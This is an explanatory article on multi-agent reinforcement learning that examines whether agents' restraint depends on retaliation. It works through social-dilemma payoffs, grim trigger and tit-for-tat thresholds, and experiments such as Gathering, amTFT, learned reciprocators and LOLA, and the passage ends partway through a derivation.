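# Restraint that depends on retaliation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

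## What does it mean for an agent to hold back because of retaliation?

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Over time it shifts its behaviour towards actions that have brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. They may harvest the same berries, trade fruit, or knock one another out of the game with a beam. Such agents often learn to leave each other alone. A common explanation is that harming another agent provokes a response, and the attacker loses more reward from the response than it gained from the harm. Whether this explanation fits a given case depends on how its terms are defined and on how the attacker's gain compares with its loss.

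### Agents, returns and partners

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For example, a reward two steps away counts for 25 percent of its value at γ = 0.5 and 98 percent at γ = 0.99. The discount factor can represent either the agent's patience or the probability that the game continues for another step, and the calculation is the same for both.

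The usual model of a shared environment is the Markov game. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after all the agents act, and a separate reward function for each agent. In most environments relevant here, an agent sees only part of the state. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the game becomes a single-agent problem, and the policy with the highest return is the best response to those policies.

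Real partners do not stay fixed, because they are learning too. The simplest way to cope is to ignore the fact. An independent learner learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents of this kind and described the assumption as a sort of bounded rationality, since such agents do no reasoning about one another's learning. Their agents used Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate a little way towards

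r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action open to it in the new situation s′.

A partner's retaliation affects the agent through the second term of the update rule, the estimate of future reward. If harming the partner leads to situations with little reward, the estimated value of the harmful action falls and the agent stops choosing it. The rule does not distinguish losses caused by retaliation from any other losses. For an independent learner, a partner that hits back is like a floor tile that gives a shock, and the agent has to experience either one a few times before its estimates reflect the loss.

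### Social dilemmas

Restraint is only a puzzle where harming others pays, at least for the moment. The smallest model of this is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe it: R for each player when both cooperate, P for each when both defect, T for a player that defects on a cooperator, and S for the cooperator on the receiving end. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when the payoffs satisfy four inequalities:

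1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S. Steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which they label greed, or P > S, which they label fear, or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear. Restraint here means passing up an action that would raise one's immediate reward at another's expense, so it requires greed. In Leibo and colleagues' Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 4 and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 3, so an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate has no higher reward to pass up.

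When agents move around a world collecting apples and firing beams, cooperation stretches over hundreds of moves and comes in degrees, and each player can watch what the other is starting to do. A single choice between two actions models this poorly, so Leibo and colleagues applied the inequalities to policies instead. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with two non-overlapping sets of policies, one that implements cooperation and one that implements defection. For one policy from each set and a given starting state, each player's long-run return is R if both use the cooperative policy and P if both use the defecting one. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are starting states for which these four returns satisfy the inequalities.

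To sort policies into cooperators and defectors, researchers need a measurement and two cut-offs. In a game with a beam, for example, they can count how often an agent fires it. An agent below the lower cut-off counts as a cooperator, one above the upper cut-off counts as a defector, and one in between counts as neither.

The four payoffs are returns over whole episodes, so they already include the effects of any retaliation during play. T is what a defecting policy earns against a cooperative one. If the cooperative policies retaliate hard enough, T drops below R and the payoff table no longer shows greed, although the environment and its temptations have not changed.

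For more than two players, Du and colleagues compare the average returns of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators varies. Fear means that defectors earn more than cooperators when few agents cooperate, and greed means that they earn more when many do. Du and colleagues call a dilemma "intertemporal" if some defecting policy gives the highest return over the next few steps whatever the others do. An agent that holds back in such a dilemma gives up this short-run gain.

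### What can make harm unprofitable

One thing that can cancel the gain is punishment, by the victim or by others. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe a suite of more than 50 environments, with over 250 test scenarios that pair trained agents with players they have never met. In one of its environments, a berry-growing game for sixteen players, anyone can zap anyone else. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark on it. A second zap within 50 steps removes the target from play for another 25 and costs it 10 reward, as much as five berries of its favourite colour. (The same beam is useful for driving rivals away from berries, so a zap alone does not prove that anybody is punishing anything.)

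A partner can also retaliate without a weapon, by no longer cooperating. This works as long as the agent was getting something from the partner that it would rather keep.

An agent may also hold back because harming another player takes effort or carries risk, however the victim reacts. Aiming a beam takes skill, and it takes time that the agent could spend gathering. In a Melting Pot environment where players start in separate rooms, an invader has to break through walls that are themselves a source of reward, and the broken walls never come back. An agent that holds back only for reasons like these would do so even if the victim could not react at all.

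Only punishment and the loss of cooperation count as retaliation. An agent's restraint depends on retaliation if it would end once nobody responded to harm, while the gain, effort and risk of the harmful act stayed the same. In practice, the reasons for restraint are mixed. An agent may leave its neighbour alone partly because the neighbour shoots back and partly because shooting is hard, and an observer can't tell how much each reason contributes just from seeing the agent hold back.

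### A worked example

Melting Pot includes a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1. These payoffs satisfy all four inequalities, since 3 > 1, 3 > 0, 6 > 5, and both 5 > 3 and 1 > 0. In the full game, players walk around collecting green tokens for cooperation and red tokens for defection. When two players meet, the mix of tokens in each player's inventory determines how much that player cooperates. The calculations below leave out the walking and treat each encounter as one step in which each player either fully cooperates or fully defects.

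Take first a partner that cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. Game theorists call this policy grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates with it earns 3 in every round, for a return of 3/(1−γ). If it defects, it earns 5 once, and after that the best it can do is defect as well, for 1 a round: 5 + γ/(1−γ) in total. Cooperating pays if

3/(1−γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1−γ),

which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. In terms of the general payoffs the threshold is (T−R)/(T−P), the temptation divided by the whole distance the agent has to fall. It lies below 1 exactly when R > P, the first inequality on the list.

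Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. As Axelrod (2000) describes it, the strategy cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Permanent defection against it earns the same 5 + γ/(1−γ) as before, so γ ≥ 1/2 is enough to rule that out. But the agent can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. Tit-for-tat defects in the rounds when the agent cooperates, then cooperates in the next round, when the agent defects again. The agent's rewards are then 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a return of 5/(1−γ²). Steady cooperation does at least as well only if 3(1+γ) ≥ 5, which requires γ ≥ 2/3.

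Jones and Zhang (2004), in *Rationality and bounded information in repeated games*, proved that if an agent's opponents use only certain limited information about the history, no policy does better than the best one that uses the same information. Tit-for-tat depends only on the agent's last move, so finding the best response to it only requires checking policies that also depend only on that move. From a cooperative start, these reduce to cooperating throughout, defecting throughout, and alternating.

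The alternating policy also shows why the third inequality is needed. Its threshold, (T−R)/(R−S), is below 1 exactly when 2R > T + S. If 2R ≤ T + S, an agent would not cooperate steadily with tit-for-tat, however patient it was.

An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever the agent does to it. Defecting on it earns 5/(1−γ) and cooperating earns 3/(1−γ), so defecting is better at every γ. The returns for an impatient, a middling and a patient agent come out like this:

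| What the agent does | Partner | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Any of the three | 3.75 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Always defects | Grim trigger or tit-for-tat | 5.25 | 6.5 | 14 |
| Alternates | Tit-for-tat | 5.21 | 7.81 | 26.3 |
| Always defects | Unconditional cooperator | 6.25 | 12.5 | 50 |

At γ = 0.6 the agent cooperates with grim trigger and exploits tit-for-tat every second round. At γ = 0.9 it cooperates with both. But a higher γ does not protect the unconditional cooperator, which never retaliates. The agent gains 2/(1−γ) by exploiting it, and this gain rises from 2.5 to 20 across the table as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

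A partner that does retaliate may still do so too mildly to deter defection. Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates after any round in which both players made the same choice and defects after any round in which they differed. Suppose two Pavlov players are cooperating and one defects once, then goes back to the rule. With Melting Pot's payoffs, it earns 5 instead of 3 in that round and 1 instead of 3 in the next, and then cooperation resumes. It gains 2 and loses 2 a round later, so it comes out ahead for any discount factor γ below 1. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) gives the general condition for Pavlov to sustain cooperation as γ > (T−R)/(R−P). With Melting Pot's payoffs the right-hand side is 1, so the condition can never hold.

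A best response also takes advantage of any defection the partner leaves unpunished. Melting Pot includes grim partners that ignore the first defection and start defecting only after the second. Against such a partner, an agent with γ above 1/2 does best to defect once and cooperate from then on. Agapiou and colleagues point this out, but add that the agent cannot know in advance that its partner is lenient. The same caveat applies to all these calculations, because they assume that the agent knows its partner's policy.

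The thresholds apply to the discount between encounters, but designers set γ per time step. The Melting Pot agents used 0.99. In the two-player version of the game, trained agents usually had more than 50 encounters in an episode, and episodes lasted at least 1,000 steps. With an encounter every 20 steps, the discount between encounters is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, well above both thresholds. With one every 40 steps it is 0.67, barely enough for tit-for-tat to deter, and with one every 70 steps it falls just under 1/2, where even grim trigger no longer deters. Agapiou and colleagues note that less trained agents take longer to interact. By this arithmetic, an agent early in training could have encounters too far apart for retaliation to deter it.

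These calculations don't include the partner's loss. When the agent defects on a cooperator, the cooperator's payoff falls from 3 to 0. If it fell to −1,000 instead and the agent's own payoffs stayed the same, none of the thresholds would change. For an agent that maximises only its own return, whether restraint is worthwhile depends on how the partner responds. The partner's loss matters if it changes that response or if the designers have included it in the agent's reward.

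### Optimal policies and trained agents

All of this concerns optimal policies, but there are good reasons to expect the policy an agent learns in training to differ from the optimal one.

There may be several stable outcomes for learners to reach. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, by Usui and Ueda, identifies the only three deterministic policies with a memory of one round that can be stable when both players learn by reinforcement and end up with the same policy: always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov. The sums above show why tit-for-tat is not among them. A tit-for-tat player must defect after its partner defects. If the partner also plays tit-for-tat, each player then alternates between payoffs of 5 and 0 forever. Any γ high enough to make cooperation worthwhile also makes it better to forgive the defection, so a reward-maximising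 learner facing a copy of itself has no reason to keep playing tit-for-tat, even though it is the best-known reciprocal policy.

The details of learning affect which stable outcome the agents reach. Bertrand and colleagues studied Q-learners that play against copies of themselves, with payoffs and a discount factor under which Pavlov is stable. They proved that learners that start by always defecting can end up playing Pavlov if their initial estimates of the value of cooperating are optimistic enough. We cannot predict this from best responses alone, because always defecting is also an equilibrium of the same game.

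Agents can also cooperate without any threat of retaliation. Bertrand and colleagues contrast their own learners with the memoryless learners in earlier theoretical work. A player that cannot remember past rounds cannot retaliate, because it does not know what its partner did, but such players can still settle into cooperation as a by-product of how their estimates change. An onlooker could not distinguish this from cooperation under threat without defecting against the players and watching what they did next.

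In the example, patience (a higher γ) makes an agent more careful with partners that retaliate. But in both of the games that Leibo and colleagues built, agents with a higher γ defected more readily. In the apple-gathering game, they suggest, this is because knocking out a rival brings no immediate reward. The reward comes later, as apples collected without competition from the rival, and only an agent that gives weight to the future learns to pursue it.

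## Why does the power to hit back often fail to prevent harm?

The games in which more patient agents defected more readily date from 2017, and their agents used very small neural networks. In one of these games, Gathering, aggression grew even though both players carried the same weapon and could hit back with it.

### The Gathering experiment

Leibo and colleagues put two agents in a small grid world with a patch of apples. Collecting an apple gave an agent a reward of 1, and the apple grew back after a set number of frames. Each agent could also fire a beam in the direction it was facing, and two hits removed the other agent for a set number of frames. Removal didn't directly change either agent's reward, so the only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself for a while.

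Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in what the agent sees and estimates the Q-value of each action. The default discount factor was 0.99 and training ran for 40 million steps. The researchers measured aggression by how often agents fired the beam, relative to the time both players were in the game.

In experiments that varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removals were long. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

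In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) also varied the agents themselves. Agents with a higher discount factor fired more, except where apples grew back so fast that one agent could not have collected them all. Agents fired less when the replay batch, the store of recent experience from which the network learns, held a million steps rather than 100,000. The researchers suggest that the extra experience helped agents to dodge more than it helped them to aim. Larger networks made agents more aggressive at every level of apple scarcity. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so agents with smaller networks were probably more peaceful partly because they aimed poorly.

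In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both wolves are close by. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game, because hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

### Why return fire did not deter

Leibo and colleagues tested what game the agents were in by matching peaceful policies, trained where apples were plentiful or removed players returned quickly, against aggressive ones from harsher settings. Most of the social dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which an agent facing an aggressor does better by being aggressive too. Two aggressive players tended to take turns removing each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples that a player who never fired didn't get.

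A rough calculation shows what this does to deterrence. Suppose the patch yields one apple per step and two peaceful players take half each. An attacker spends ten steps chasing and aiming, during which it gathers nothing, and then has 25 steps alone with the whole yield. If both players fight, neither gathers during the ten steps of fighting, and they take turns at winning the 25 steps alone. The numbers are invented, but they give these discounted returns:

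| What the agent does | What the rival does | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | Never fires | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Attacks whenever it can | Never fires | 3.3 | 67.8 |
| Attacks first, then takes turns | Fights only once attacked | 3.2 | 39.8 |
| Never fires | Attacks whenever it can | 3.3 | 16.1 |
| Takes turns after losing the first fight | Attacks whenever it can | 0.1 | 28.0 |

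Against a rival that never fires, an impatient agent does better to keep picking apples, while a patient one does better to attack, because attacking takes time away from picking and the benefit comes only later. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the order is reversed, with the gain from defecting coming first and any loss coming later.

The last two rows show why the agent fires back. If the rival attacks whatever the agent does, a patient agent gets 28.0 by fighting and 16.1 by holding back. It fires because firing brings apples, and it would keep firing if the rival stopped, so the rival has nothing to gain by stopping.

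The beam is strong enough to deter attacks in this example. If a rival held its fire until attacked and then never stopped fighting, a patient attacker would get 39.8, compared with 50 from peace. But the agent does not face a rival whose behaviour depends on its own. Longer removals can make attacking worthwhile even against that kind of rival. If a hit removes a player for 100 steps instead of 25, striking first is worth 64.4 at γ = 0.99, while peace is still worth 50. The attacker gains more, and the victim has to wait longer before it can respond. This may partly explain why long removals made the trained agents more aggressive, although a threat of longer removal might seem the better deterrent.

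### Twelve agents in one orchard

An aggressor might fare worse when more than two players can hit back. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained twelve independent deep Q-learners in a larger world where players pick apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. One hit from the beam removes a player for 25 steps. As in Gathering, hitting a player earns no reward and takes time away from picking.

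For about the first 900 episodes the agents found no benefit in the beam and quickly learned not to use it. They also got better at picking apples, so much better that they began to strip the orchard, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500 they discovered that removing a rival saves scarce apples for the shooter. They then learned to fire in conditions of greater and greater abundance. (The orchard recovered, because at any moment some of the pickers were out of the game. With the beam disabled, agents used the apples much less sustainably.)

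Perolat and colleagues then compared policies that used the beam with policies that did not, in groups of twelve with varying numbers of each. After 3,000 episodes, the shooters earned more than the non-shooters in every mix. In the only equilibrium, all twelve players shot, though the group as a whole did best when seven did not. So even an agent facing eleven shooters did better by shooting. We can learn little about reciprocators from this comparison, because neither kind of policy was selected for holding fire until attacked.

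The beam let agents control territory. When only one of the twelve could fire it, that agent kept the others out of a small area, harvested there sustainably and collected more than they did. On maps with walled regions, where all twelve could fire, the first agent to learn to exclude the others took most of the reward for a long time. On one of these maps, where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up, even though they could fire too.

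### What retaliation needs in order to deter

How strongly must a partner's behaviour depend on the agent's? Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give an exact answer for a simple form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, with b larger than c. The partner cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperates and with probability q after it defects. Wolfe and Plotkin call the difference, r = p − q, the partner's degree of reciprocity. If the agent cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, the partner cooperates in a fraction q + rx of them, and the agent's average payoff per round is

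b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

Cooperating more raises this payoff only if r is greater than c/b. A partner that always defects and one that always cooperates both have r = 0, so neither gives the agent any reason to cooperate. The same is true in Gathering of a rival that always fires and one that never does.

The formula also accounts for how strongly the partner responds. With c/b = 1/2, a partner that always returns cooperation but forgives half of all defections has r = 1/2, and the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If the partner forgives more than half, the agent does better by defecting.

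The formula leaves out delay because it uses long-run averages. Delay weakens deterrence partly because agents discount later losses. It also makes credit assignment harder, meaning it is harder to work out which earlier action led to a reward or loss. A Q-learner's update passes a loss back one step at a time. If retaliation comes 35 steps after a shot, the estimates for the situations in between have to fall before the estimate for the shot does.

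An agent can learn that shooting brings retaliation only if the situations that follow a shot look different to it from those that follow no shot. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, note that the agents of Leibo and colleagues used feedforward networks, which have no memory of earlier frames. If a rival comes back into view and the frame looks the same whether or not the agent just shot it, the network has to give both cases the same value, so the coming retaliation can't count against the shot. The rival, too, can't retaliate for a shot that it neither remembers nor sees.

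Finally, the partner has to be retaliating already, because an agent can only learn from penalties it has experienced. Agents usually start training by acting at random, and a random partner is no more likely to hurt an agent that has just hurt it than one that hasn't. Bertrand and colleagues found that their Q-learners could learn to cooperate through Pavlov, but that if those learners act entirely at random, the only stable policy they can learn is to always defect.

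### Why independent learners seldom get there

The clearest demonstration comes from the baseline that Foerster and colleagues compared with their own method. Its agents, which they call naive learners, learn independently, and each adjusts its policy in the direction that most increases its return against the partner's current policy. They played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When one player exploited the other, the exploiter received 0 and the exploited player −3. The agents could remember the previous round, and the discount factor γ was 0.96. With these payoffs, the discount threshold is 1/2 for both grim trigger and tit-for-tat, so either policy would have deterred a partner this patient.

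Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents. The agents learned to defect whatever had happened in the previous round, and their average reward was −1.98, almost exactly that of permanent mutual defection. One version of the experiment trained them with the exact gradient, which gives the precise effect of each small change in policy on an agent's return against its current partner, so noise and credit assignment can't explain the failure.

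The likelier explanation is that the gradient leaves out the main benefit of punishing a partner, which is that the partner learns to behave better. A naive learner's update treats the partner's policy as fixed, so it gives no credit for this later improvement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, naive learners still learn to defect against defectors, because defecting earns more reward in that round anyway, but they fail to sustain cooperation with cooperators. Where punishing reduces an agent's own reward, as in the orchard, agents have no reason to learn it as a deterrent. The agents there stopped using the beam early on and resumed only when it brought them apples.

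Because both agents are learning, each also faces a non-stationary environment, in which the results of the same action keep changing. If one agent happens to retaliate, its partner needs time to learn from this, and by then the first agent may be defecting all the time. In Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, each agent takes its partner's next learning step into account when updating its own policy. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat.

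Wolfe and Plotkin found that variation in learning rates can decide whether a population learns to cooperate. They simulated 2,500 learners, each following the gradient of its average payoff against the whole population, with c/b = 1/2, the same ratio as in Foerster and colleagues' game. Policies were random at the start, and every agent could raise its payoff by cooperating less, whether its partner had just cooperated or defected. When all agents learned at the same rate, the whole population ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied widely, the population ended up cooperating, with agents that returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections. Some slow learners still had high reciprocity after the others had stopped forgiving defection, which was enough to make reciprocity profitable for the rest. An isolated pair has no other learners to keep reciprocity profitable.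 Small random changes to the agents' updates also led large populations with uniform learning rates to cooperate, but pairs of learners with the same noise still ended in mutual defection.

### Do independent learners still fail?

Agents have become much more capable since 2017, but memory and larger models do not seem to be enough to solve the problem. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose sequence models take in the whole history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that trained only against another learner learned to defect against each other. Agents learned to cooperate when half of their games were against a varied set of players with fixed strategies and they had to work out from play whom they were facing, but they defected if the researchers gave them that information.

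*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) used plain independent deep Q-learners as a baseline in spatial games. In one game, Coins, either player gains by picking up any coin, but the other player loses reward if the coin was of its colour. The agents, which earned different amounts per coin, picked up both colours indiscriminately, and their average return fell to zero. In a version of the orchard with ten agents, half of which earned less per apple, the baseline agents again ended up overharvesting and zapping more.

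In another variant by Demir and colleagues, only one of the two players is penalised for theft. After that player takes the other's coin, only its own coins appear for the next 25 steps, and it loses 2 points each time the other player takes one. If both players take half of all coins regardless of colour, each coin that appears in this period leaves the penalised player half a point worse off on average than it would otherwise have been. More than two such coins would outweigh the 1 point it gained from the theft. The plain learners kept stealing, and the penalised player ended up with lower returns than its partner. The results don't show whether the penalty was too small or the agent failed to connect it with the theft.

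There are exceptions, such as the simulations Bertrand and colleagues cite in which Q-learning programs that set prices for competing firms learned to keep prices high through reward and punishment. Their own proof that Q-learners can learn the Pavlov strategy assumes self-play in which both players share a single table of Q-values, so whenever one becomes more willing to cooperate, the other does too. Two separate learners may not change together, and one that begins to cooperate may be exploited until it stops.

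## How do agents learn restraint from partners who retaliate?

Agents that learn independently seldom learn to reciprocate, and without partners that reciprocate, they have no incentive to hold back. Some researchers address this by building an agent that retaliates from the start and training selfish agents against it. Others change how agents learn so that an agent benefits from punishing its partner.

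### A retaliator made from two policies

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduces approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), a version of tit-for-tat for games in which cooperating and defecting are long sequences of moves. The agent learns a cooperative policy and a selfish policy through self-play, in which copies of an agent train against each other. Each copy receives the sum of both players' rewards when learning the cooperative policy, and only its own reward when learning the selfish one.

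In play, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by deviating from it:

1. It compares the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. If they differ, it simulates many copies of the game. Half start with the action the partner took and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is the gain from deviating.
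2. It adds this gain to the total.
3. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for k steps. It chooses k by simulation, so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is a number above 1.
4. It then resets the total to zero and cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that a fully informed partner does best to cooperate with such an agent if, from every state, the partner's return from mutual cooperation exceeds its return from mutual selfishness by more than d*/γ. Here d* is the most the partner could gain by a single deviation, and it is divided by γ because punishment starts one step after the deviation. The proof also assumes that the selfish policy is the partner's best reply during the punishment.

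In Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, a single defection gains 5 − 3 = 2, and mutual cooperation is worth 2/(1−γ) more than mutual defection. The condition is therefore 2/(1−γ) > 2/γ, or γ > 1/2, which is also the threshold for grim trigger. But amTFT doesn't have to punish forever, as grim trigger does. Punishing for k rounds lowers the partner's return by 2(γ + γ² + … + γ^k). At γ = 0.9, one round lowers it by 1.8 and two rounds by 3.42, so two are enough if α is only slightly above 1. At γ = 0.6, three rounds are needed.

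amTFT returns to cooperation unconditionally, so a player that never stops defecting can exploit it again after each punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α each time.

All this requires the agent to know its partner's rewards and to have a simulator of the game. The same two researchers proposed another switching rule, consequentialist conditional cooperation. According to *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), the agent still uses knowledge of the others' rewards to train a cooperative and a selfish policy beforehand, but during play it looks only at its own recent rewards and defects when they fall below a cut-off. Harm that leaves the agent's rewards above the cut-off goes unpunished, so a partner playing a best response would take as much as the cut-off allows. The agent could also punish a partner that did nothing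 to provoke it, if bad luck lowered its rewards.

### What selfish players did against it

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other player, that player loses 2. They ran 1,000 games for each pairing of policies. The table gives the average total reward of the player named in each row.

| Player | Partner always uses the cooperative policy | Partner always uses the selfish policy | Partner is amTFT |
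|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Selfish policy | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

Against a partner that always cooperated, the selfish policy earned 109 and left the partner with −56, while cooperating earned 68. Against amTFT, the selfish policy earned 32, while cooperating earned 65.

amTFT did not exploit the unconditional cooperator, although that partner would never have retaliated. It switches to a selfish policy only after its partner has gained by deviating from cooperation. Its designers wrote this restraint into the rule, and an agent that maximised its own reward would have exploited the cooperator for the reward of 109.

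The tournament also included a grim-trigger agent that switched permanently to the selfish policy as soon as its partner took an action it didn't expect. In Coins there are often several equally good routes to a coin, so this agent treated harmless choices of route as defection. Two copies of it earned only 2 each. Retaliation can deter harm only if partners can avoid being punished by behaving well, but a cooperative player earned −56 against this agent, while a selfish one earned 3.

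The players in the tournament had stopped learning. In a second experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich kept one player's policy fixed and trained a selfish agent against it from scratch. Agents trained with an unconditional cooperator learned to take its coins. Agents trained with the selfish policy also learned to take every coin they could, but more slowly, because their partner reached most coins first. Agents trained with amTFT learned to leave its coins alone, and both players ended up with more reward.

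This comparison comes close to a direct test of whether restraint depends on retaliation. The learner's reward for taking a coin was the same with all three partners, and both the unconditional cooperator and amTFT were willing to cooperate, but the learner held back only with amTFT, which would retaliate. However, each learner met only one kind of partner, so the experiment did not test what happens when the threat is removed after an agent has learned restraint.

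The evidence from Lerer and Peysakhovich's other game, the video game Pong, is weaker. They changed the rewards so that a player who scored earned 1 and the other player lost 2, so two cooperative players do best by hitting the ball gently back and forth. The selfish policy again did well against an unconditional cooperator, earning 13 while the cooperator lost 26. But the full tournament results list −4 for both the cooperative and the selfish policy against amTFT, while the summary of the same tournament gives cooperation an advantage of 2.5 points. They also tried and failed to train new learners against amTFT in Pong. The threat works there only on a learner that weights later rewards heavily, and their training algorithm was unstable with such a learner.

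### Reciprocators in groups of five

Extending amTFT to larger groups is hard. In Cleanup, for example, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from a river, and removing waste earns nothing. The group does best if some players clean while others pick, so there is no single cooperative policy to judge each player against.

Eccles and colleagues therefore gave their reciprocators an extra reward for matching the behaviour of a selfish co-player. The extra reward at each step is

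−(N_own − N_other)²,

where N is a running score of how nice a player has been, with older actions counting for less. In one version the researchers wrote the scoring rule themselves. In Coins, it subtracts a point for each coin taken from the other player. In the other version, the reciprocator learns to score the selfish agent's actions by estimating how much each of them raises or lowers its own expected return. After training in Coins, it scored the theft of one of its coins at −0.35 on average and other actions at about zero.

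The reciprocator has to respond within the episode. Eccles and colleagues also tried reciprocators in Cleanup that only imitated the selfish agent's overall policy, without the extra reward, and the group did no better than a group of selfish agents. A player that comes to resemble its co-player over many episodes doesn't react to particular actions, so the co-player can't learn which ones provoke a reaction.

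In Coins, a selfish agent trained with a reciprocator left more of its partner's coins alone than one trained with another selfish agent, and the pair earned more in total. Neither version of the reciprocator matched the nearly perfect cooperation amTFT had produced. Eccles and colleagues think this is because amTFT's switch between two distinct policies gives the learner a clearer signal than the reciprocator's gradual adjustment.

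In the five-player games, one selfish agent trained with four reciprocators. In Cleanup, it learned to lead the reciprocators on regular trips to the river. In Harvest, a version of the orchard game, groups of selfish agents stripped the trees early. They picked their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas a group picking at an even rate would average halfway. Groups with reciprocators also started to strip the orchard, but they later recovered and picked more sustainably.

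Four reciprocators give a fifth agent a much stronger incentive to clean than it would have alone. Suppose an agent misses c apples during a spell of cleaning, and that cleaning brings each of the five players b apples. An agent that cleans alone gains b − c. If the four others match what it does, it gains 5b − c, so cleaning is worthwhile even when b is only a little more than a fifth of c. The agent loses that gain if it stops cleaning, because the others stop too.

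Eccles and colleagues then took a selfish agent that had learned to clean and continued training several copies of it together, without any reciprocators. The copies soon cleaned less, and the group's reward fell. Removing the reciprocators took away the threat of retaliation, but it also took away their cleaning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing punishment from the effect of losing helpful partners. In terms of the calculation, each copy was back to gaining b − c.

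To measure how much the reciprocators responded to the selfish agent, Eccles and colleagues trained a network to predict every player's actions in Cleanup and used the strength of its internal links as a measure of influence. The selfish agent's influence on the reciprocators was 0.97 with the hand-written scores and only 0.35 with the learned scores, compared with 0.27 between agents in an all-selfish group. Even the fairly weak response with the learned scores was enough to change what the selfish agent learned.

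### Taking the partner's learning into account

In these experiments, the designers either built in the retaliation or added a special reward for it. LOLA, a method from Foerster and colleagues, instead changes the learning rule and gives the agents only their own rewards.

Write V¹ for the agent's return and V² for the partner's. Each depends on the parameters of both players' policies, θ¹ and θ². A naive learner changes θ¹ in the direction that most increases V¹ while θ² stays as it is. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the return it will have after the partner's next learning step,

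V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η∇₂V².

Here ∇₂ stands for the rate of change with respect to the partner's parameters, and η is the size of the partner's step. For small steps, this leads to an update in the direction

∇₁V¹ + η(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V².

The first term is the naive update. The second combines how much a change in the partner's policy would affect the agent's return with how much a change in the agent's policy would alter the direction in which the partner learns.

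We can see why this leads to tit-for-tat in Wolfe and Plotkin's game, with its cost c and benefit b. Let p and q now be the LOLA agent's probabilities of returning cooperation and of forgiving defection, with r = p − q, and let the partner cooperate in a fraction x of rounds. The partner's payoff is bq + (br − c)x as before, so its next learning step changes x by η(br − c). The agent's own payoff is bx − c(q + rx), which rises at a rate of b − cr as x rises. The LOLA update then moves p and q in proportion to

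- for p: ηb(b − cr) − cx
- for q: −ηb(b − cr) − c(1 − x)

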